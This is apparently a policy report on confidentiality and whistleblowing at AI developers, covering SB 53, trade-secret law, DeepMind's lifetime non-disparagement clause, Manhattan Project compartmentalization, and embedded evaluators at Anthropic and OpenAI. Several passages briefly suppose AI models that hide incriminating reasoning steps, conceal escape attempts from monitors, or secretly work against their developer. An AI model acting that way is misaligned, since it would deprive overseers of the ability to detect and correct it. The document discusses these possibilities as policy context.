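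Section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars a developer from making or enforcing any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. This should include the rules of a project compartment. If someone inside one of OpenAI's tents had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe, the company could not lawfully stop them from telling a covered colleague with authority to investigate, even one outside the tent. But it could still forbid them from asking a friend on another team for a second opinion about an odd result.

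### Retaliation and anonymity

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove in the cases it covers. An employee has to show only that a protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can also block the punishment while the case is running, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. These rules don't help someone whose original complaint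 falls outside the law. Concerns about child safety fall well outside the definition of catastrophic risk, so the executive would probably need to show that she had reported a suspected violation of some other law.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of $500 million, the minimum annual revenue for a large developer. The threat of a lawsuit for damages is a stronger deterrent.

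Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company has to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and share all reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. As Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains, the sharing requirement does not apply to an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

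An employee may use this channel on a good-faith belief, but is protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who sincerely suspects a danger on thin evidence can therefore send a report and have no claim under the section if managers work out who sent it and retaliate. LawAI says companies could often identify the sender, and the law does not explicitly bar them from trying. Compartments make this easier because if only twelve people know about a training change, an anonymous report about it has at most twelve plausible authors.

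### Trade secrets and the federal bills

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 deals with a different threat to employees, liability for revealing a trade secret. A person who tells a government official or an attorney a trade secret in confidence is immune from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", according to the text reproduced by PolicyRisk. The immunity also covers trade secrets included in court filings made under seal.

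This immunity is wider than SB 53 in one respect, because it covers contractors and consultants. PolicyRisk explains that employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, and that an employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or attorney's fees from the employee who wasn't notified. But a subsection reproduced on Lexaris excludes "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", so an employee who gets around a compartment's access controls to collect evidence could still be liable for that access.

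California law bars a company from retaliating against a covered employee who warns the state's attorney general about a catastrophic risk, even if the employee does not allege that anyone has broken a law. If such a warning contains a trade secret, however, the federal immunity does not clearly apply, because the employee is not reporting a suspected violation. If the company sued over the secret, a court would have to decide whether the lawsuit was itself illegal retaliation under California law. An employee can reduce the legal risk by including as little technical detail as possible, but this makes the warning harder for the attorney general to assess.

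Congress has been considering broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of federal AI-related law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. It would also protect those who report security weaknesses that might let foreigners steal certain AI technology, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board.

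A separate draft, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, combines whistleblower protections with independent safety audits. It would also override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The final wording would determine whether the override applies to SB 53's protections for employees.

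### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

In autumn 2026, some of Google DeepMind's British staff discovered that they had signed a promise not to criticize the company, much like the one Kokotajlo refused. On 21 October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work and that in principle she could never criticize the company. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for legally protected disclosures. He had raised this formally in September and said nothing changed.

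Current staff then checked their own contracts. The Washington Post reviewed one and interviewed two employees, who said the clause made it harder to warn the public about AI. One employee called the technology "really consequential", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Dozens of staff joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

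Google responded twice, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October, an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed "the post-termination aspect" from the terms for new hires. New employees still may not disparage the company while they work there. Existing contracts have not changed, and the staff want Google to amend those too. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that promising not to use a clause is not the same as deleting it, since a company can change its mind.

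Google also says that it encourages open discussion of safety, gives staff internal channels for raising concerns and prohibits retaliation. But Kirsch wrote that staff are "scared to speak out about AI safety" (quoted in Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). The clause probably affects public criticism more than private conversations with outside researchers. Telling them that a monitoring method has failed is more clearly a confidentiality problem. But a nervous employee may not separate the two, particularly if the news makes Google look bad.

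### British and European rules

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term of a worker's agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a failing listed in the Act, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Danger to one person can be enough, a far lower threshold than California's.

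In Britain, protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. The Act most readily protects disclosures to the employer, a legal adviser or an official regulator for the subject. A worker who tells anyone else must normally also believe the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and have a good reason for not relying on the usual recipients. A warning to a newspaper can qualify, but a casual exchange of research results rarely would. IBTimes UK reports that one DeepMind employee doubted that the lifetime clause was enforceable and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

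The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to breaches of the Act itself. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so it mainly helps people who work in the EU. They can report inside the company or to a public authority. They may go public if those reports get no proper response, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The directive also protects relatives from retaliation, which SB 53 does not. LawAI thinks this gap in SB 53 could discourage whistleblowers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

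### One finding and four recipients

Suppose a safety researcher at a large Californian developer learns that a change in training has made a new model's reasoning harder to read. She has seen no misbehaviour. She considers telling a regulator, the company's board, an outside evaluator the company has authorized, and a friend at a university.

On these facts alone, the law probably wouldn't protect her disclosure. Harder-to-read reasoning weakens a safeguard, but it isn't yet a specific danger of mass death or enormous damage. The law might protect her if she also found that the model can now hide an attempt to escape the company's control and could cause a catastrophe if it succeeded. It might also protect her if the company's published framework promises to keep the reasoning readable, because she could then report a violation. The table assumes that she has evidence of one of these kinds.

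| Recipient | Protection from retaliation under California law | Federal trade-secret immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, for a catastrophic danger if she is a covered employee, or for a suspected violation whatever her job | Yes, if she reports a suspected violation in confidence |
| Board | Probably, on the same conditions | Does not apply, but she would be telling the company its own secret |
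| Authorized evaluator | No, so she depends on the company's permission | No, in ordinary cases |
| Friend at a university | No | No, unless the friend is an attorney and she only wants to report a suspected violation |

Whether the law protects an employee depends partly on which agency she tells. SB 53 does not protect her if she tells the Office of Emergency Services about a catastrophic danger, even though companies must send their own incident reports there. The general whistleblower law does protect her if she reports a suspected violation to that office, because it covers reports to any government agency.

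The uncertainty about the board comes from the words "a person with authority over the covered employee". The board as a whole has such authority, but a single outside director may not. The anonymous channel would avoid that question, but her report might not reach the directors for three months, and the company might have released the model by then. If SB 53 had been in force in 2023, it might have helped Aschenbrenner, who received a formal warning after sending his memo to board members. The definition of catastrophic risk includes the way a company stores its models, but he would still have needed to be a covered employee and to show a specific danger.

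If the employee shares the finding with the evaluator, her legal position depends on what the company has allowed. If the company's permission covers this finding, she breaks no rule and needs no legal protection. If managers later decide that she went too far, as OpenAI said of three researchers in 2026, SB 53 gives her no defence based on the evaluator's role. She might argue that the evaluator was an indirect route to a government official, since the trade-secret immunity allows indirect disclosure. But that immunity would require her only purpose to be reporting a suspected violation, which is hardly the case in an ordinary evaluation.

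The conversation does not become a protected report even if the friend has spent years studying how models hide their reasoning and is the person best able to say whether the finding matters. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so she could lose her job over the conversation even if the friend told nobody.

### The case for a narrow law

In most informal sharing, researchers tell each other that a technique failed or that a result looks odd, usually without accusing anyone of anything. The laws protect reports of danger or wrongdoing made to people who hold some office, so they don't cover these exchanges.

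There are good reasons for lawmakers to stop there. An attorney general can investigate a company while keeping its secrets, but a friend can do little about a danger except tell others. A right to share every safety finding would also be easy to abuse, because such findings overlap with algorithmic secrets. An engineer about to join a competitor could hand over a list of failed training methods and call it safety information. A judge would then have to decide which technical details were about safety, which is harder than deciding whether someone reasonably feared a catastrophe. Spider's Web adds that employees may misjudge a risk, lack context, or simply disagree with a lawful decision.

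A narrow law has drawbacks too. A finding may be most useful to other researchers well before it becomes evidence of a specific danger. Officials may also be unable to do much with the reports they receive. LawAI says that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law, and that the state's agencies need access to specialists to judge AI risks.

To meet the legal test of reasonable cause, the researcher may also need expert advice on whether hard-to-read reasoning makes a catastrophe more likely. She can consult an attorney about the legal question and, if she suspects a violation, disclose trade secrets to that attorney. She has no similar right to consult scientific experts outside the company.

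Legislators could fill this gap without protecting every conversation between friends. The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted staff to be able to go to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A law could name such organisations, bind them to secrecy and let employees consult them before deciding whether they have a danger to report. Companies could also do this voluntarily, since SB 53 does not prevent a developer from giving staff wider permission than the law requires.

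## What earlier restrictions did to safety and invention

The effects of some earlier restrictions are better documented than those of restrictions at AI companies have been so far. In 1944, secrecy in the American atomic bomb programme kept workers at a uranium plant from learning that their way of handling the material could kill them. Two economists have since used patents to estimate how invention changed when the US government ordered inventors to keep their work secret, and when states closed the saloons where people met. Only the uranium case is about safety, and it depends heavily on one man's memory. The patent studies cover far more cases.

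### The green bottle at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and designed the weapons at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, and Oak Ridge had to raise that share.

When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split and release two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of the neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain amount, called the critical mass, each split causes at least one more on average and the reaction keeps going. Water greatly reduces that amount because it slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium-235. A tank of dissolved uranium can therefore start a chain reaction with a small fraction of the uranium a bomb needs. The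 radiation could kill people nearby, though the tank would not explode like a bomb.

Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalled how this fact failed to reach the plant. He was then a young physicist at Los Alamos. By his account, no group had the whole picture:

| Group | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Army officers | Roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed | That much less was dangerous in water |
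| Senior staff at Oak Ridge | That the plant was separating uranium | How the bomb worked |
| Workers at Oak Ridge | Their own tasks | What the plant was for |
| Physicists at Los Alamos | How neutrons behave in water | How the plant moved and stored its solutions |

The officers had concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb, an amount Feynman put at "20 kilograms or whatever it was".

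Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, found the mistake by accident. Staff at Oak Ridge kept failing to measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and instructions from Los Alamos did not help, so Segrè asked to visit the plant. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but he insisted. At the plant he saw people wheeling a large bottle of green liquid, a solution of uranium nitrate in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said they would. "Won't it explode?" he asked. According to Feynman, the Army took the alarm that followed as proof that it should never have let any information reach the plant.

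People at Oak Ridge could not ask about slow neutrons because they had not heard of them, and Los Alamos had no reason to send a warning until Segrè saw the bottle. Project compartments at an AI company can fail the same way.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, telegraphed Segrè to inspect the entire plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts of uranium, Robert Christy's for solutions and Feynman's for dry powder in boxes. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman took both sets of results to Oak Ridge. He found the plant worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but missed more boxes just behind the wall, and neutrons could pass between the two stacks.

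Before Feynman's meeting with the plant's managers, a lieutenant told him that the colonel wanted him to give instructions without explaining neutrons. Feynman answered that people could not obey a set of rules unless they understood how it worked. He added, using words Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there were fully informed. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed.

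### Rules without reasons

Feynman then explained to the managers and engineers why slow neutrons were dangerous, how far apart to keep the material and how cadmium absorbs neutrons. All of this was elementary at Los Alamos. The plant set up small groups to do their own calculations, and its engineers began to redesign the equipment.

A rule that Feynman later worked out for the engineers helps to show why the explanation mattered. The historian of physics Peter Galison, in *Feynman's War*, reports it from the Los Alamos archives. Let U be the fraction of fast neutrons that slow down, and F the fraction of slow neutrons that go on to split a nucleus. Each of those splits yields about 2.15 new fast neutrons, so the reaction just sustains itself when

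2.15 × U × F = 1

Suppose, with invented figures, that each split nucleus releases an average of 2.15 neutrons, 80% of them slow down, and 60% of those split another nucleus. The product is 1.03, so the reaction grows. If cadmium absorbs enough slow neutrons to cut the 60% to 50%, the product is 0.86 and the reaction dies out. Someone who understands this calculation can work out what a flood or a leaking pipe would do, which is impossible with only a limit in grams.

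Galison describes an officer using such knowledge in November 1944. Lieutenant Colonel John Ruhoff took Feynman's preliminary figures for some new storage tanks, made his own estimates and suggested coating the tanks with cadmium. Feynman calculated that at most 20% of the neutrons leaving one tank would enter others and that the floor and ceiling would send back about 40%, so no more than 60% would return. The design was already safe with 80% returning, so Feynman could show Ruhoff why the tanks did not need the cadmium.

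An AI company faces a similar choice when it passes a warning from one project to another. Suppose a team finds that rewarding a model for tidy reasoning teaches it to leave out incriminating steps. The company could forbid other teams to reward tidiness without explaining why. A team that obeyed might still reward brevity and get the same result, because it didn't know the rule's purpose. Giving the reason would help that team, but it would also reveal more about how the first team trains its models.

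### How far to trust Feynman

Feynman liked to tell stories in which he came out well. In *Feynman and the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) quotes the physicist Murray Gell-Mann as saying that Feynman spent a great deal of time and energy "generating anecdotes about himself". So it matters which parts of the story other sources support.

The archives support the technical part of Feynman's story well. Galison dates the meeting to 25 April 1944 and lists Colonel K. D. Nichols, who may have been the colonel in the story, among those present. Feynman had inspected the plant and spent the previous night writing his report. He told the managers they could store any amount of natural uranium safely. For uranium enriched to 50%, he gave a limit of 350 grams in water without cadmium. That is less than 2% of the 20 kilograms he remembered as the Army's figure, so his claim that water cuts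 the dangerous amount to a tenth or a hundredth is about right. He kept advising the plant's engineers until September 1945.

Galison's account of the visit does not mention Segrè or the argument over what Feynman could say, so Feynman is the only source for those parts. Feynman's claim that the plant "would have blown up" is also doubtful. By his own account, Oak Ridge had separated only tiny amounts of uranium-235 at the time. The warning came before the danger was acute, and somebody else might have noticed the problem later. But the archives show that the plant needed detailed advice on a serious hazard, and that its engineers found the advice useful enough to keep asking for more.

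### Groves's compartments and the Los Alamos meetings

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, deliberately compartmentalized it. Workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission.

Los Alamos was an exception. Its scientists had seen compartments obstruct research in other war work and strongly opposed them. The Army let them talk freely inside the laboratory and in return put it on an isolated plateau behind guarded fences, where censors read the mail. Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium where scientists heard about the whole laboratory's problems and progress. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Groves complained about the breadth of the discussion and Oppenheimer replied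 that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but exclude technicians.

Groves also barred engineering details of the Oak Ridge plant from the colloquium. So even the most open part of the programme gave physicists no regular chance to hear how the plant stored its solutions.

Feynman also describes how secrecy held back the technicians. The Army had sent young recruits to Los Alamos to run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission from the security staff for Feynman to explain the work to them, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. The explanation was not the only cause of this ninefold increase in their rate. Feynman had also replaced a supervisor who had become absorbed in playing with the machines, and the group had learned to run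 several problems at once. But he says the recruits invented some of the improvements themselves once they understood the work.

The openness at Los Alamos also made spying easier. Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Ted Hall all passed secrets from the laboratory to the Soviet Union, and Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that Groves's security forces caught none of them there. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020) reports that historians have since confirmed a fourth wartime spy, Oscar Seborer. Fuchs was a physicist whose colleagues trusted him completely. Feynman once borrowed Fuchs's car and later learned that Fuchs had been using it to carry secrets to Santa Fe.

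Compartments would probably have limited what Fuchs could take, since he was entitled to hear about work well beyond his own. They would have done less to limit Greenglass, an army machinist who spied even though the rule on technicians presumably kept him out of the colloquium. The laboratory also guarded its papers badly. Feynman found that he could pull secret documents out through a gap in the bottom of a padlocked wooden cabinet. OpenAI later had a similar mismatch. Its rules about conversation were strict, but many employees could read its code repository.

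The spies at Los Alamos are weak evidence against the colonel's decision at Oak Ridge, because he released a specific set of facts to people who already worked inside the Army's sites and needed those facts to avoid an accident. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee, receives information in a similar way today. Neither arrangement would let an employee share such information with a friend at a university.

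The colonel also had an easier decision than an AI company usually has. An accident would have hurt the Army's own workers and delayed its uranium supply, so the Army had a strong reason to listen. The physics was settled, and Feynman could give the answer in grams. A researcher who warns that a model's reasoning has become harder to read can seldom say how much harm will follow or when, and much of that harm may fall on people outside the company.

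### Secret patents in the Second World War

Groves's rules bound people who worked for the government, but the US Patent Office could also silence private inventors. Between 1940 and 1945 it issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. An order halted examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the office lifted nearly all of them at the end of the war.

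The economist Daniel Gross (2019), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied how the orders affected later invention. He looked at whether companies that had patented in a field before the war did so again afterwards, and compared fields in which the office had sealed many applications with fields in which it had sealed few. In his summary for VoxEU, he reports that companies more exposed to secrecy were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and that this lasted until at least 1960.

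Gross found that the move away from these fields came mainly from companies outside the wartime research effort, which had no government customer. This suggests that the end of the war was not the main cause. Military demand had been highest in these fields, but if companies had left mainly because it fell, the government's suppliers would be expected to leave in the greatest numbers. Suppliers were probably less affected because they could still sell a secret invention to the Army, while other companies could do little with theirs.

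Gross found that the orders also seem to have reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from ITIF, an American think tank on technology policy, reports his finding that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940. The 1940 inventions could have been secret for five years and the 1945 ones for only a few months, so the gap is consistent with longer secrecy doing more damage. But the 1945 inventions may also have differed in other ways. Patent records also don't show whether a company stopped inventing or kept inventing in secret.

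The orders kept the technology out of public view, as the government wanted. An AI company could reasonably expect its own restrictions to also work, at least for things that employees can't easily memorize.

The study's findings on follow-on invention are the most relevant to safety research, since outside researchers also build on earlier results. But patent holders usually want to publish, and the government stopped them. In an AI company, the employer wants secrecy, and often nobody with a financial interest opposes it. The wartime orders also ended together, while most AI companies' secrets have no set end date. By the time a company would be willing to share a safety finding about a particular model, it may be useless to outsiders.

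### What Prohibition did to conversation

Gross studied written disclosures. Informal conversations are hard to study because they leave no such record, as Michael Andrews, another economist, explains in an article for the Cato Institute. People also choose whom they talk to. If inventive people enjoy each other's company, they may talk often and invent a lot without the conversations causing the inventions.

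Andrews (2021), in *Bar Talk*, compared patenting before and after state Prohibition laws in wet counties, which still had saloons, and in counties that were already dry. The laws closed the saloons in the wet counties and changed little in the dry ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that patents fell from 100 a year to 95 in a wet county and rose from 100 to 110 in a similar dry one. The wet county would then have about 14% fewer patents than if it had followed the dry county's trend. Andrews estimated the real effect at 8 to 18% fewer patents a year.

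Closing saloons also put people out of work and changed how much they drank, so lost conversation is not the only possible cause of the fall in patents. Andrews therefore looked at inventors who would have lost less conversation. Atlas Obscura's *How Prohibition Tossed a Wet Blanket on America’s Inventors* reports that patents fell much less among women, who were generally unwelcome in saloons, and among serial inventors, many of whom worked for companies and could talk to colleagues at the office. A general slump in the county should have reduced women's patents as well. The result for women doesn't rule out an effect of alcohol itself, since men did most of the drinking in saloons, but we would expect both results if conversation mattered.

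The effect seems to have been temporary. David Perell, a writer who recommended *Bar Talk* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, wrote that it lasted three years, after which people found new ways to socialize. His figure comes from a one-line summary, so it is best treated as approximate. If the effect had stayed at full strength for three years, a county that would otherwise have produced 100 patents a year would have lost between 24 and 54 in total.

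The 8 to 18% figure is not a good guide to AI safety, because saloons served inventors of every kind, and those inventors had no mobile phones. The differences between groups may be a better guide. Safety staff inside a company resemble the serial inventors because they still have colleagues to talk to, though project compartments limit those conversations. Independent researchers in San Francisco, who have relied on friends at the companies, are more like the saloon's regulars. Academics elsewhere who never heard the gossip have less to lose directly, as women did when the saloons closed.

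A similar recovery is harder to count on at AI companies. Prohibition laws banned alcohol but not conversation, so a man whose saloon had closed could have the same conversation in a barber's shop or a friend's kitchen. An AI company's confidentiality rule applies wherever the employee goes. Two friends who may no longer discuss a model over lunch may not discuss it anywhere else without the company's permission.

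## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was encouraging its staff to discuss their work with six employees of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The six work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. OpenAI promised something similar in September and signed narrower contracts with four organisations in November. These are the most developed attempts so far at an exemption for safety findings, a rule that frees certain safety information, or certain people who receive it, from a company's confidentiality restrictions.

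### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Reuters reported that the METR team has office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and model architecture remain off limits.

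METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may also explain what kind of information is missing, without revealing the information itself. In return, the six have accepted binding agreements, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

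Reports differ on whether METR can see details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early version of the Reuters story, lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic may redact, which suggests that METR can see them. The later version says architecture is entirely off limits. Clubic reports that Anthropic normally withholds architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that Anthropic says it generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. This helps reconcile the two versions, since METR could learn some details that Anthropic would later remove from a report.

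For informal sharing, the invitation to staff matters more than the hardware. Take the hypothetical company of 4,000 people again, and suppose that 200 of them know a safety technique has failed. If each has only a 1% chance of mentioning it to METR, and their choices are independent, the chance that METR hears about it is

1 − 0.99^200

or about 87%. The real chance would be lower, because people on one team tend to keep quiet together. But an outsider with a few friends at the company could not come close to it, since most of those friends would not know about the failure.

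METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. The table sets out what each level allows.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
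| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and simulated attacks, and is talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Newer partners start with less access while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. Faculty is therefore probably in the first tier, though neither Reuters nor Clubic says so.

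### Who controls what evaluators publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the private talks said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's position appeared to have changed in its talks with some evaluators.

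Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions.

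The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. This would discourage informal sharing, since an engineer is unlikely to describe a failed safeguard to METR while a colleague from another department listens. Another measure was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. That would do less harm, though an evaluation group would need a separate team for each company.

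On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose limits on access and redactions. Anthropic's reported terms meet much of the last request. Neither Reuters nor Clubic reports whether the team's conversations with staff are private, or how soon METR may publish. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings, and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord that Anthropic and OpenAI signed that month calls for independent evaluation but does not specify such details.

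### OpenAI's pilot and its four contracts

OpenAI had already tried a more closely supervised arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two organisations could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more transparency in future.

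In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and those in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
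| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
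| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; pre-approved models, documents and researchers; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |

Under Apollo's terms, its team may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

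Suppose an OpenAI engineer who is not on the approved list notices that a monitor misses one kind of misbehaviour. She could tell Apollo only if OpenAI knew that they were talking. She might decide not to, a few weeks after the company dismissed three colleagues who had worked with outsiders. At Anthropic, she could go to METR's desks and tell its staff directly. The rule on attestation is easier to defend than this restriction, because it keeps one person's mistaken remark from becoming a published finding and lets readers learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

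OpenAI replied to critics that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that there is a process for getting statements on what they have learned informally, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack, and said that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had given protection against blind spots as a reason to bring in outsiders. A list of approved contacts works against that purpose, because whoever writes it has to guess who knows something important.

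METR's team at Anthropic can look at anything except a few restricted subjects, while OpenAI's assessors can look only at what their agreements allow. The difference matters most for unforeseen dangers, which nobody could have written into a contract. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The exception for intellectual property could cover a large share of unpublished safety findings.

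OpenAI may be more open than Anthropic in one respect. Its list of resources for assessors includes source code and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Someone who can read the code that defines a model can usually work out its architecture. But OpenAI decides what to share according to the needs of each evaluation, so an assessor may never see that code. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October.

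### How METR handles redactions

METR has developed a way to tell readers of a redacted report how much the missing parts matter, which helps them make better use of it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for its Frontier Risk Report. They also let METR review non-public evidence about whether they could keep agents under control. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the joint public report, but they had no editorial control over the report.

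According to the "redaction summary statement" at the start of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no company's redactions removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. Under this procedure, a company can hide evidence without hiding the judgment METR bases on it. As a hypothetical example, METR could write that a company's monitoring would probably miss a slow theft of data, and that part of the evidence for this is confidential. Readers could not check that part, but they would know that METR had seen it and what METR concluded from it.

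If METR normally includes the statement, leaving it out of a report would also give readers a reason to ask what is missing. This works only if METR is free to decide whether to include it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. If such a post lacked the statement, it might mean that something important had been removed, or only that OpenAI had not approved the statement.

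When Anthropic writes a risk report itself and redacts the public version, METR reads the full text and judges the redactions. In its review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR (2025) noted that the public version contained much of the evidence Anthropic cited. By March 2026, METR was assessing redactions on four criteria, including their general scope and whether it agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public (METR, 2026). It also tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Redacted text can therefore still contribute to a public argument if someone independent has read it.

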